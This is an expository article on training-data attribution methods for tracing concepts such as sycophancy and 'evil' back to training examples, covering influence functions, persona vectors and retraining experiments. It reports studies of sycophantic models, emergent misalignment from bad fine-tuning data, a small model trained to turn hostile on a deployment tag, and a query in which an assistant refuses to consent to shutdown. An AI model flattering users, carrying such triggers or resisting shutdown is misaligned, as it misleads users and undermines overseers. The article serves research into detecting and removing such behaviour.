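# How precisely training-data attribution can isolate influence on a single concept

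## What it means to trace a concept to training examples

Training-data attribution means working out which training examples are responsible for something a neural network does. An attribution method takes one behaviour and gives every training example an influence score for how much that example contributed. The behaviour can be as narrow as one predicted word, or it can be a concept, such as a rule of grammar, a fact, a style of painting or a character trait. Concepts are harder to trace because the scores may pick out a wider set of examples that merely resemble the ones the network learned the concept from.

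Suppose a language model produces sycophantic responses, such as agreement with users' false claims and praise for bad business plans. Its developer wants to find and delete only the training examples responsible, because deleting too much would also make the model lose traits worth keeping, such as ordinary politeness.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for something close to that list for sycophancy. They used three families of small open models (SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B) whose makers have released checkpoints from each stage of training and most of the data. They found most of the sycophancy in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. Researchers usually blame a later stage, preference training, in which the model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. On each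 of three benchmarks, the fine-tuned checkpoint in every family scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the model did after preference training. Yang and colleagues then extracted from each model a direction in its internal activations that tracks agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly samples of the training data lined up with it. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from fine-tuning. Datasets built around personas tended to score high, and the top datasets contained many named people and words like "glad" and "fun".

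The direction may be tracking warmth as much as sycophancy, since cheerful text about a Mr Johnson is not flattery. A high score also doesn't show that the data made the model sycophantic. Yang and colleagues call the scores suggestive, not causally definitive. Defining sycophancy also takes care. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if it agrees with a false claim. Of its contrasting examples, 29% are replies that agree with a user who was right, and a detector that had learned only to spot agreement would misclassify all of them.

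### From removing one example to a formula

In the plainest, counterfactual sense, a training example is responsible for a behaviour to the extent that the behaviour would change if the model were retrained without that example. Measuring this directly is called leave-one-out removal, and it is impractical for a large model because it takes a full training run per example. An influence function estimates the result from the existing model.

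The technique comes from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel's 1974 influence function measured how sensitive an estimate is to a single data point. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into deep learning. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest network anyone had tried it on before had 300 million.

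The derivation is short. Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples, the loss being a number for how badly the model predicts an example. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. The minimum moves slightly. The slope of the training objective is zero at the old minimum and has to be zero at the new one as well, and that condition fixes how far the parameters move per unit of added weight. The chain rule then turns the movement of the parameters into a change in whatever quantity f the developer cares about:

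$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\ast)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta^\ast)$$

Here f is the target quantity, a differentiable number that represents the concept. For sycophancy, it might be the log-probability of one fawning reply. A positive score means that more weight on z raises f. Deleting z corresponds to setting ε to −1/N, so the predicted change in f is the score divided by −N.

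The meaning of an influence score's sign varies between papers. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, omit the minus sign because they score the effect of removing an example instead of giving it more weight. When f is the loss on a test input, as it often is, an example that raises f makes the target output less likely.

The target gradient, ∇f, is the direction in parameter space in which f, the number measuring the concept, rises fastest. It is the only part of the formula specific to the concept. The training-example gradient is the direction in which the loss on the training example z rises fastest. Training on z moves the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. If that movement increases f, then z supports the concept.

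The score places the inverse of the Hessian H between the two gradients. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how steeply the loss climbs in each direction away from the minimum. Koh and Liang describe the inverse as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points, because it shrinks moves that would raise the loss on many of them and gives more weight to moves that would barely affect them. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, the target gradient is 2 and the training-example gradient is −3. For the same example and concept, the score is 1.5 if the curvature is 4 and 12 if the curvature is 0.5.

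Correcting for curvature matters for concepts because some parameter changes affect nearly everything the model does, and a score without curvature counts them in full. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), the correction favours influence specific to the concept over directions that disturb the model broadly. Koh and Liang give an older example, a logistic regression classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the curvature, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, but including it showed that many of those images hurt. So a training example can contain a concept and still make the model worse at recognising another instance of it, even in a model as simple as logistic regression.

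### What neural networks do to the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that it curves upward in every direction there (otherwise H has no usable inverse), and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually violate all three assumptions. A network with more parameters than its data can determine has many equally good minima, connected along directions in which the curvature is zero. Developers also stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting, at a point where the loss may curve downward in some directions.

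The usual repair replaces H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature for the common loss functions, and adds a small constant, called damping, to its diagonal so that the inverse always exists. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) examined what the repaired formula measures. They trained five networks on handwritten digits, deleted one random example at a time, and compared the estimated change in test loss with the actual change after retraining from scratch. The rank correlations lay between −0.08 and 0.12, effectively zero. Each figure is rough because it comes from only twenty deletions, but none of the five suggests that the formula predicts the effect of retraining.

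The same estimates agreed much better with a different experiment, at rank correlations from 0.52 to 0.99. This experiment starts from the trained model, reduces the weight on one example, and lets the parameters adjust under a penalty for moving away from their current values and from the model's current predictions. Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how the existing model changes when an example is given less weight, which doesn't tell a developer what a model that had never been trained on the example would be like.

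Koh and Liang reported that their influence estimates agreed well with retraining on a convolutional network. They restarted training from the trained parameters and checked only the 100 most influential examples, and both choices probably improved the agreement.

A trait like sycophancy is probably learned from thousands of examples, many of which teach nearly the same thing, so removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Even that small change can be lost in the random variation between training runs. Better mathematics would not remove this additional difficulty. In practice, most methods estimate a group's effect by adding up the scores of its examples. This is also an approximation, and it can fail when examples substitute for one another, because each example scores low even though the trait depends on the group.

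### From a trait to a target quantity

The formula works with any differentiable f, whether or not f represents the concept. The standard choice is the loss on one query, meaning one test input with its answer. Grosse and colleagues used as a query a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 highest-scoring training sequences shared short strings of words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the highest-scoring sequence for the same query was closer in meaning. It was a science fiction passage in which a ship's computer seems lonely and keeps asking its crew for reasons.

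Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that no single query can capture sycophancy, because a model can be sycophantic in many different words, and that a single query also biases the ranking toward examples that share its phrasing. They instead set f to the activation along a concept direction. This direction can come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from a model's internal activations. It can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct those activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They tested this mainly on emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that appears when developers fine-tune a model on narrow bad data such as insecure code.

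### The main families of methods

Attribution scores take the least compute when they leave out the curvature. TracIn, a method from 2020, takes the dot product of the query's gradient and each training example's gradient, then adds up the results over several checkpoints saved during training. If both gradients point the same way, the example counts as helpful. This method doesn't need a matrix inverse, but it also doesn't correct for training updates that affect all of the model's outputs.

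Other methods keep the curvature but approximate it, because a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter is too large to store. K-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and approximates its curvature with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC, the version that Grosse and colleagues used, keeps the axes that K-FAC finds and re-estimates the curvature along each. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) compresses the gradients with a random projection, then treats the network as a logistic regression, for which a good attribution formula already existed. It averages the results over a few trained models. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) presents TrackStar, which also compresses gradients. TrackStar reduces the weight of components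 shared by all of a task's queries and scales every gradient to the same length, so that long passages don't score higher just because their gradients are larger. Chang and colleagues used it to search all 365 million passages in the training corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model.

These methods use the finished model or a few snapshots of it, while another group follows the training run itself. SOURCE, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe it in *dattri-LLM*, approximates how an example's influence spreads through later updates. MAGIC, introduced by Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) in *MAGIC*, differentiates through every step of the run to get the exact derivative of the model's output with respect to each example's weight. To test its predictions, they deleted random 1% portions of the training set and retrained with the random seed held fixed. The predictions had a rank correlation with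 the retrained models' true losses of 0.96 for a small image classifier, against 0.25 for the best earlier methods, and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B. Each query needs its own pass back through training, which takes about as much computation as training did, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), but that one pass gives predictions for every possible deletion.

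Datamodels attribute outputs to training examples through retraining rather than gradients. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output, and fit a linear formula that predicts the output based on which examples were included. The fitted coefficients are the attribution scores. Because the scores come from actual retraining, they are a natural reference for methods that need less compute, but Park and colleagues estimate that datamodels require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models.

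The baseline for text is BM25, a search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It does not use the model. Any attribution method meant to find text about a concept should outperform BM25, but several do not.

### Three meanings of precision

Tracing a concept "precisely" can mean that the top-ranked training examples contain the concept. Precision at k measures this as the share of the k highest-scoring examples that are instances of the concept. For sycophancy, with k set to 100, it is the share of the top 100 examples that contain flattery. This is the easiest check to run because it requires labelled data but no retraining.

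The claim can also mean that the scores predict what retraining would do. The common measure of this is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. They train models on random subsets of the data, add up the scores of the examples in each subset, and compute the rank correlation between those sums and the retrained models' outputs. A method can have a high LDS even if its top examples look irrelevant to a human reader, as long as those examples do change the model's output.

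Work on facts shows that the training examples that state a fact can differ from those that most affect whether a model gets it right. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on short encyclopedia abstracts and tried to find the abstracts behind each fact it had learned. They scored each method on how close to the top of its list it ranked an abstract stating the fact, with 1 as a perfect score. BM25 scored 0.77 and TRAK scored 0.42. But when they removed each method's top abstracts and trained again, accuracy on the facts fell by 10% for BM25 and 34% for TRAK. Removing the abstracts that the benchmark lists as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 12%.

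Labelling errors may explain some of this, as Park and colleagues concede, but hardly all of it. They suggest that the model may combine facts from separate abstracts or learn from sentence patterns. For example, an abstract saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help the model predict the word for a person from Korea.

Chang and colleagues found the same split with TrackStar at a much larger scale. BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at placing a passage that states the fact near the top of its list. But one extra training step on a TrackStar passage raised the probability of the right answer over two and a half times as much as a step on a BM25 passage. An extra step is weaker evidence than retraining, which was not feasible for a model of that size, but it supports the same conclusion. A developer therefore can't establish whether a list is right by checking for flattery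 near the top.

The sycophancy case also calls for a third kind of precision, where acting on the scores changes the target concept and leaves other concepts alone. Neither precision at k nor the LDS measures this, because each is computed for one target at a time. A change to any other concept is an off-target effect, and it can appear in unexpected places. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that support particular facts. The filtered model gave correct answers to some questions that the full model had got wrong. Their explanation is that possible answers compete, so removing "Warsaw" from the training text stopped it from crowding out "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

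That side effect happened to be welcome. Deleting the persona datasets at the top of Yang and colleagues' ranking might have less welcome ones. Persona dialogues may well teach a model to flatter, but they presumably also teach it to stay in character and to adapt to the person it is talking to. Deleting them would remove all three behaviors.

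## Aiming attribution at a concept direction

Suppose a developer wants to find the training data behind a fawning reply to someone who plans to open a cat café. The loss on that reply is the sum of the model's prediction errors on each word. Flattery in the training data would lower this loss, but so would anything that helps the model predict the word "café", the layout of a business plan or a closing question. An influence function combines all of these effects, and in a long reply the flattery may make up only a few of the words.

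Averaging over more queries helps only with the features that vary between them. Averaging over a hundred fawning replies would get rid of the cafés but keep whatever the replies have in common, such as being advice in English. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, remove the common part with a contrast. They sampled ten replies to each of 44 prompts from a model fine-tuned on bad advice, and had a second model score how well aligned each reply was. They then subtracted each prompt's average score and weighted the replies' gradients by the results. Good and bad replies to the same prompt get weights of opposite sign, so the features they share mostly cancel.

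Kowal and colleagues drop the loss altogether and target a concept direction, a method they call Concept Influence.

### Where the direction comes from

The directions in their main experiments are persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the same recipe to 53 traits. They instruct a model to show the trait and collect its replies, then instruct it to avoid the trait and collect those replies too. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two sets:

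$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Here D⁺ holds the replies that show the trait, D⁻ holds the ones that don't, and h(x) is the activation at one layer, averaged over the tokens of reply x. Researchers can check the vector by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. If the replies become more sycophantic, the vector has some causal connection to sycophancy.

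The idea of attributing a direction to data is slightly older. In 2023, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* combined probes with TRAK to find which inputs mattered most for a concept a network had learned at a given layer.

### From Concept Influence to a simple projection

Let a(x) be the activations at the chosen layer on input x. The activation along the direction is the dot product of v and a(x), which replaces f in the influence function:

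$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta \big[v^{\top} a(x_{\text{test}})\big]^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

The rest of the formula stays the same. As the test input, Kowal and colleagues use the fine-tuned model's replies that a judge model rates highest for the trait. They tried using the top reply alone and averaging the gradients over the top five, and found little difference. The target gradient is zero for every parameter above the chosen layer, since those parameters can't change an activation below them. Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, anything a training example changes in those higher layers adds nothing to its score.

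Computing these gradients for every training example is slow. Two much faster scores follow from the same formula after some drastic simplifications. To see them, split each gradient with the chain rule. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix that records how far each activation at the layer moves when each parameter moves. The target gradient is then J<sub>test</sub><sup>⊤</sup>v. For the parameters that matter, the training-example gradient is J<sub>z</sub><sup>⊤</sup>∇<sub>a</sub>ℒ(z), where ∇<sub>a</sub>ℒ(z) is the slope of the loss with respect to the activations. Setting the curvature matrix H to the identity gives

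$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) \approx -\,v^{\top} J_{\text{test}}\, J_z^{\top}\, \nabla_a \mathcal{L}(z)$$

This step discards the correction for curvature, as TracIn does.

The product J<sub>test</sub>J<sub>z</sub><sup>⊤</sup> describes how a training step carries over from one text to another. The same parameters produce the activations on both texts, so a step that shifts the activations on the training example also shifts them on the test reply, and the product gives the size and direction of that shift. Setting it to the identity as well leaves

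$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) \approx -\,v^{\top} \nabla_a \mathcal{L}(z)$$

The formula no longer includes the test reply, so the score assumes that a training example affects the activations for every other text in the same way as it affects those for its own text. That may be roughly true when the training data and the test prompts are alike, but it is a strong assumption when the training example is a maths problem and the test reply is about revenge.

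What remains, −∇<sub>a</sub>ℒ(z), is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training reply more likely. Projection difference, the data-screening score from Chen and colleagues' persona-vector work, replaces it with a difference between two sets of activations:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{pd}}(z) = v^{\top}\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

Here y is the reply in the training data and y′ is the model's own reply to the same prompt x. Kowal and colleagues call this a first-order approximation of Concept Influence. The last step is closer to a plausibility argument than a proof, since nothing guarantees that the gradient of the loss points from the model's own reply toward the training reply. They also drop the minus sign early in their derivation, and the substitution has the correct direction only if the sign is restored.

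Vector filter leaves out y′ and scores each example by v<sup>⊤</sup>a(x,y), the activation of the training reply along the direction. This saves generating a reply to every prompt, but it ignores how high the model's own reply would already score. Suppose one training reply scores 5 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own reply would score 4.5, while another training reply scores 3 and the model's own would score 0. Vector filter ranks the first training reply higher, although training on it would probably change little. Projection difference gives the first a score of 0.5 and the second a score of 3.

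Kowal and colleagues timed the four scores on 1,000 examples:

| Score | What it leaves out | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function on a query's loss | Nothing beyond the usual approximations | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Effects on layers above the direction | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | Also curvature and differences in carry-over between texts | 142 |
| Vector filter | Also what the model already does | 57 |

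So aiming attribution at a concept takes almost no extra time, and the shortcuts are much faster. At these rates, a million examples would take 16 hours with vector filter and nearly two weeks with Concept Influence. The real gap is larger, because the times for the two gradient-based methods don't include computing the inverse of the curvature matrix. The shortcuts also need only the base model, so a developer can run them before fine-tuning.

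### Removing data and retraining

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets meant to cause emergent misalignment. The datasets contain political opinions, medical advice, code, and answers to grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. Half of each dataset is benign and half is bad. One bad medical reply suggests that a diabetic skip every third insulin dose. In one maths problem, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the bad answer gives her total as 144 clips instead of 72.

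A judge model rated the fine-tuned models' answers for evil and for sycophancy, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Kowal and colleagues then ranked the training examples with each of the four methods, removed examples from the top or the bottom of the ranking, and trained again. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, they report an evil score of about 1% with the full dataset and around 10% with the selected examples.

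For the concept of evil in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Projection difference and vector filter were competitive where the training data resembled the test questions, as medical advice and opinions do. On the GSM8K data, vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than ordinary influence functions. The derivation suggests that this is because a wrong sum about clips is not evil text, so it shouldn't have much activation along an evil direction, even if training on thousands of wrong sums makes the model more evil elsewhere. Sindlinger and colleagues likewise found, in small models trained from scratch, that influential examples don't always have the target property, and a score that only measures what a text contains will miss the ones that don't.

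The results for sycophancy were different. In Qwen, Concept Influence and projection difference both beat influence functions on every dataset, but projection difference was the best method for opinions and medical advice. The base model was already about 5% sycophantic, and Kowal and colleagues suspect that subtracting the model's own replies helped projection difference pick out examples that would increase its sycophancy. In Llama, the vector-based methods beat influence functions for both traits. Insecure code caused no misalignment in Llama, so we can learn little from that dataset about which method is better there.

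A half-bad dataset is an easy test, however, because any ranking that puts most of the bad half at the top will look good, whether or not it has found the examples that matter most for evil. Some of the tenfold increase with insecure code may come from leaving out the benign half. Rosser and Lee ran a similar experiment in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, which shows how effective it can be just to recognize bad text. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples and retrained. Without removal, 18.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. Random removal lowered this to 13.9%, EK-FAC to 12.2%, and a probe score much like vector filter to 2.7%. A language model that read and rated each document caught 97% of the bad advice and reduced misalignment to zero.

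Paulo and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the Concept Influence paper, ran a harder test by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B only on harmful career advice. About 45% of the model's answers were then misaligned. Randomly removing 20% of the data barely changed this rate. Removing the 20% that their judge-weighted EK-FAC scores ranked highest lowered it to about 40%, and removing the lowest-ranked 20% raised it to almost 55%. They averaged each result over 12 training runs. Choosing which examples to remove with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, had much less effect, so influence scores can carry information about an example beyond how harmful it looks.

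The ranking of the two methods reverses when the task is to recognise bad advice. On a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while EK-FAC scored 0.917. EK-FAC still filtered at least as well as WildGuard. That is hard to reconcile with EK-FAC's weak result in Rosser and Lee's experiment, which used different data and a different target. The contrast that Paulo and colleagues built into their target may partly explain the difference.

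Using activations may account for some of the improvement, even without a concept direction. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still used a single query, but compared it with training examples using activations and the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations. The researchers added a small set of harmful examples to benign instruction data and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the mixture. The harmful examples made up 99.6% of the top 100 results with their method, against 42.5% with the best method based on parameter gradients and 5.6% with an ordinary influence function. This is another easy recognition task, because harmful requests stand out among everyday instructions, but the method did not require defining "harmful" as a direction.

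### What lies behind one violent reply

Kowal and colleagues also looked at what kinds of training data each method picks out. They asked the Qwen model they had fine-tuned on bad opinions how it would get revenge on someone who had hurt it deeply. Its reply recommended a black-market weapon and mentioned identity verification, privacy concerns and freedom of speech laws. To see which subjects were influential, they grouped the training examples by the sparse autoencoder features they activated and added up the influence in each group.

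When attribution targeted the loss on the reply, the top groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Concept Influence, aimed at the evil direction, gave the highest ranks to groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories, criminality and societal critique, and most of the influence in those groups came from the bad half of the data. These groups look much closer to the trait, but their labels still describe subjects. A sober history of slavery would presumably activate some of the same features as a racist rant about it.

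Kowal and colleagues report that the top group for Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group for the influence function. That ratio probably means little, because one score measures changes in an activation and the other measures changes in a loss. Their retraining results are better evidence. When they removed whole groups of examples, starting with the most influential, and retrained, the evil score changed more if they ranked the groups by Concept Influence than by influence functions. The gap was widest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data.

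Kowal and colleagues also ran an experiment that didn't require naming the concept in advance. They trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a deployment tag appeared in its prompt. They then compared sparse features (from crosscoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders) across versions of the model and data, with and without the hostile training, and used the new features as targets for Concept Influence. The rankings separated the training examples that taught the hostile behaviour from benign ones with an average precision of 0.946, where chance would give about 0.5. Because the model was so small and the behaviour so conspicuous, this is more a demonstration than a test of how the method would do on a subtle trait.

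### A real post-training dataset

OpenAssistant Conversations, or OASST1, is closer to what a developer would face. It contains more than 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers, and roughly 2–3% of the data is toxic. Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on the English part. They chose it over Qwen2.5 because the newer model already followed instructions well before fine-tuning. Training on all the data raised the model's score on MTBench, which tests instruction following over several turns, from 38 to 67, and raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3.

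They then ranked the data from safest to most harmful and trained on only the safest part. Vector filter gave the best result. Trained on the 5% of examples that this method ranked safest, the model again scored 67 on MTBench, but its evil score was only 0.8. It kept the full capability gain with about a sixth of the increase in harm.

The harm scores are all near the bottom of a 100-point scale, so the differences between them are less impressive than the ratio. Kowal and colleagues also found that harm rose with the amount of training data, so a model trained on any 5% would probably score below 2.3. The method deserves credit only for its improvement over a random 5%. At very small fractions of the data, Concept Influence did slightly worse than influence functions, though the difference was within the error bars. It did better above 10%. The method that needs the least compute did best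 on OASST1, where most harmful text looks harmful, but it had failed on the maths data because the harmful examples there mostly look harmless.

### Persona vectors as a screening tool

Chen and colleagues designed projection difference to flag fine-tuning data that would give a model an unwanted persona, before any training on it. Concept Influence also uses gradients from the fine-tuned model to estimate how training on one text affects another. Kowal and colleagues' results suggest that the extra computation is worthwhile mainly when the examples that cause a harmful behavior don't resemble it. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference, the older and faster method, sometimes did better.

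In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri extended persona vectors to preference training. They studied OLMo 2 7B, which had learned during that training to comply with harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. For 150 such prompts, they subtracted the activations for the earlier checkpoint's refusal from those for the later checkpoint's compliant reply, and averaged the differences into one vector. They then scored each of 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between its preferred and rejected replies lined up with that vector.

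Steering showed that the vector was fairly specific. Adding it to the earlier checkpoint made the model comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but had almost no effect on those without one. When Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs and retrained, harmful replies fell by 63%. This was a bigger reduction than they got from a language-model judge or a gradient-based method, though both of those reduced harmful replies more at the smallest removal size.

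Goodfire also found that filtering hardly changed scores for maths and instruction following but made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. One of the highest-scoring pairs rewards the model for writing a poem that mocks a public figure's looks, and one of the lowest-scoring pairs rewards it for refusing to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. Filtering removes the first pair and keeps the second, which may explain the extra refusals. Even this direction, then, seems to include some general willingness to write rude things.

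Such scores can be used to change the reward in preference training as well as to remove examples. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) subtract a concept's score from the reward, so that the model gains nothing by expressing the concept. They planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of Llama-3.1-8B's post-training data and then tried to stop the model from learning them. Filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits than changing the reward or steering during training. Sycophancy may well be such a trait, since it can run through a whole reply without being obvious in any one word.

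### When the direction mixes concepts

The quality of the concept direction limits how precisely attribution can isolate influence on that concept. If the direction also captures other concepts, even a perfect attribution method would accurately measure influence on something other than the intended concept.

When concepts occur together in the data, the direction for one can partly capture the other. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), for example, the directions for "beard" and "necktie" are similar because both appear mostly on men in the photographs of celebrities. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness also overlap, with a similarity of 0.601, where 0 would mean no overlap. Steering with the nervousness vector still changed nervousness much more than carelessness.

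Overlap between directions is a bigger problem when ranking data. With an overlap of 0.6, a text that has a strength of 2 along the nervousness direction and is not otherwise careless scores 1.2 for carelessness, which ranks it above a text that is actually careless with a strength of 1. In a large dataset, very nervous texts could fill the top of the carelessness ranking. The same could happen with sycophancy and warmth, and no one could tell from the scores.

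An obvious way to reduce overlap between concept directions is to separate them. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* reports that this worked for image classifiers, letting researchers remove one concept with less effect on related ones. But *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) describes trait directions in language models as "neither orthogonal nor independent", and making them strictly orthogonal greatly weakened steering. Some of the overlap may come from the traits themselves. If agreeable people tend to be open to new ideas, a direction for agreeableness with all the openness removed may no longer describe anything the model uses. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead breaks a vector into several candidate components and uses language models to select those that represent distinct concepts. A developer could use this method to identify the warmth component of a sycophancy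 vector before using the vector to rank data.

Better examples for building the direction would also help. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studies image classifiers, calls data quality critical to whether a direction matches its concept and suggests training on difficult negative examples. For sycophancy, these would include warm replies that correct the user. Examples are hard to collect from some models. When Zeng and colleagues tried to extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to write any evil replies, so they had to use a vector from a fine-tuned version of it.

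Comparing activations instead of words doesn't fully remove the bias toward shared words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's internal representation of a sentence is sometimes closer to that of a sentence that shares its words but means something else than to that of a paraphrase. A direction averaged over many varied replies should be less affected by this than a single query, though it could still reflect stock phrases that all the trait's examples share, such as "what a great question".

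A direction can also track a concept accurately without causing the behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) switched off individual sparse-autoencoder features in four model–autoencoder pairs and compared the effects on the model's output with predictions. Where there was an effect, predictions from a linear probe had the right sign in only 17–35% of cases, which is worse than guessing, while predictions from gradients had the right sign in 91–97%. Training examples could therefore raise the reading on a sycophancy probe without making the model more sycophantic. Checking the direction by steering guards against this, as does retraining, though retraining takes much more compute.

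### Whether the scores isolate one trait

Influence functions and Concept Influence use the same training gradients and curvature and differ only in the target, yet their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of Kowal and colleagues' datasets. As a rough comparison from a different experiment, Paulo and colleagues trained the same model with different random seeds and found that its influence scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Changing the target therefore seems to reorder the training examples far more than changing the random seed does.

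Kowal and colleagues conclude that the vector-based and gradient-based methods measure different notions of influence. If so, a developer has to choose one before asking which examples are responsible. Rankings also may not transfer between models. Across the models Paulo and colleagues compared, correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for bad automotive advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice.

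The retraining results show that all these methods can change a trait, but there is little evidence that they change only that trait. In the emergent-misalignment experiments, Kowal and colleagues report the score for the trait they filtered for. The same bad examples raise both evil and sycophancy in Qwen, so a filter aimed at evil might lower sycophancy just as much. To test isolation, researchers could rank the data by evil, remove the top examples and measure both traits, then repeat this with the data ranked by sycophancy. On OASST1, Kowal and colleagues also used MTBench, which would detect a general loss of ability but probably not a loss of warmth or humour.

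Rosser and Lee show why a drop in the target trait can mislead. They tried to filter seven broad behaviours, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, out of a small fine-tuning run of OLMo 3 7B. Whichever method they used, removing the top 10% of examples generally worked no better than removing 10% at random, with refusal as the main exception. Filtering with a probe also made the model bring up ethical frameworks less often, but the other six behaviours fell as well. The retraining had gone badly, and the model had barely learned to act as an assistant.

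## Attributing image concepts and internal components

Image generators raise the same problem as the fawning reply about the cat café. Suppose a model draws Pikachu in pencil, and the company that owns the character wants to know which training images taught the model to draw Pikachu. TRAK, a method from another group, scores training images for their influence on the whole picture, so it returns mostly other pencil drawings. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a method that builds on TRAK but scores training images for their influence on the character alone.

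*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) lists Concept-TRAK alongside methods that limit attribution to one region of a generated image. In a pencil drawing of Pikachu, selecting a region can separate the character from the background, but not from the drawing style, because the character and the pencil strokes occupy the same pixels.

### A contrast between two prompts

Concept-TRAK works on diffusion models, which are trained to predict the random noise added to an image. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, following a prompt. The usual training loss is the squared error of the noise prediction. This loss is a poor target for attribution because it covers everything in the image and its gradient varies with the random noise. D-TRAK and DAS, two earlier methods for diffusion models, use quantities that vary less but still score the whole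 image.

Concept-TRAK replaces the target loss with a contrast. Let ε(x<sub>t</sub>; c) be the noise that the model predicts in a noisy image x<sub>t</sub> when the prompt c is "pencil drawing of Pikachu". Let c₋ be the same prompt without the concept, "pencil drawing". The difference between the two predictions is what the word "Pikachu" contributes:

$$\delta = \epsilon_\theta(x_t;c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t;c_-)$$

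The target loss is the squared distance between the model's prediction and a copy of that prediction shifted along δ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = \big\|\, \text{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t;c) + \lambda\,\delta\big] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t;c)\,\big\|^2$$

Here λ sets the size of the shift, and sg ("stop gradient") means that the shifted copy is treated as a constant when taking the gradient. The gap between the prediction and its shifted copy is λδ by construction, so the loss is useful mainly for its gradient. A step that lowers the loss moves the prediction along δ, toward more Pikachu but not more pencil. The contrast is much like the one behind a persona vector, but it is between two prompts instead of two sets of replies.

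The training loss has the same form, but replaces δ with the shift that would bring the model's estimate of the clean image closer to a given training image. The influence score combines the two gradients, with the inverse curvature between them as before. It is high when an update that helps the model reproduce the training image also makes it draw more Pikachu.

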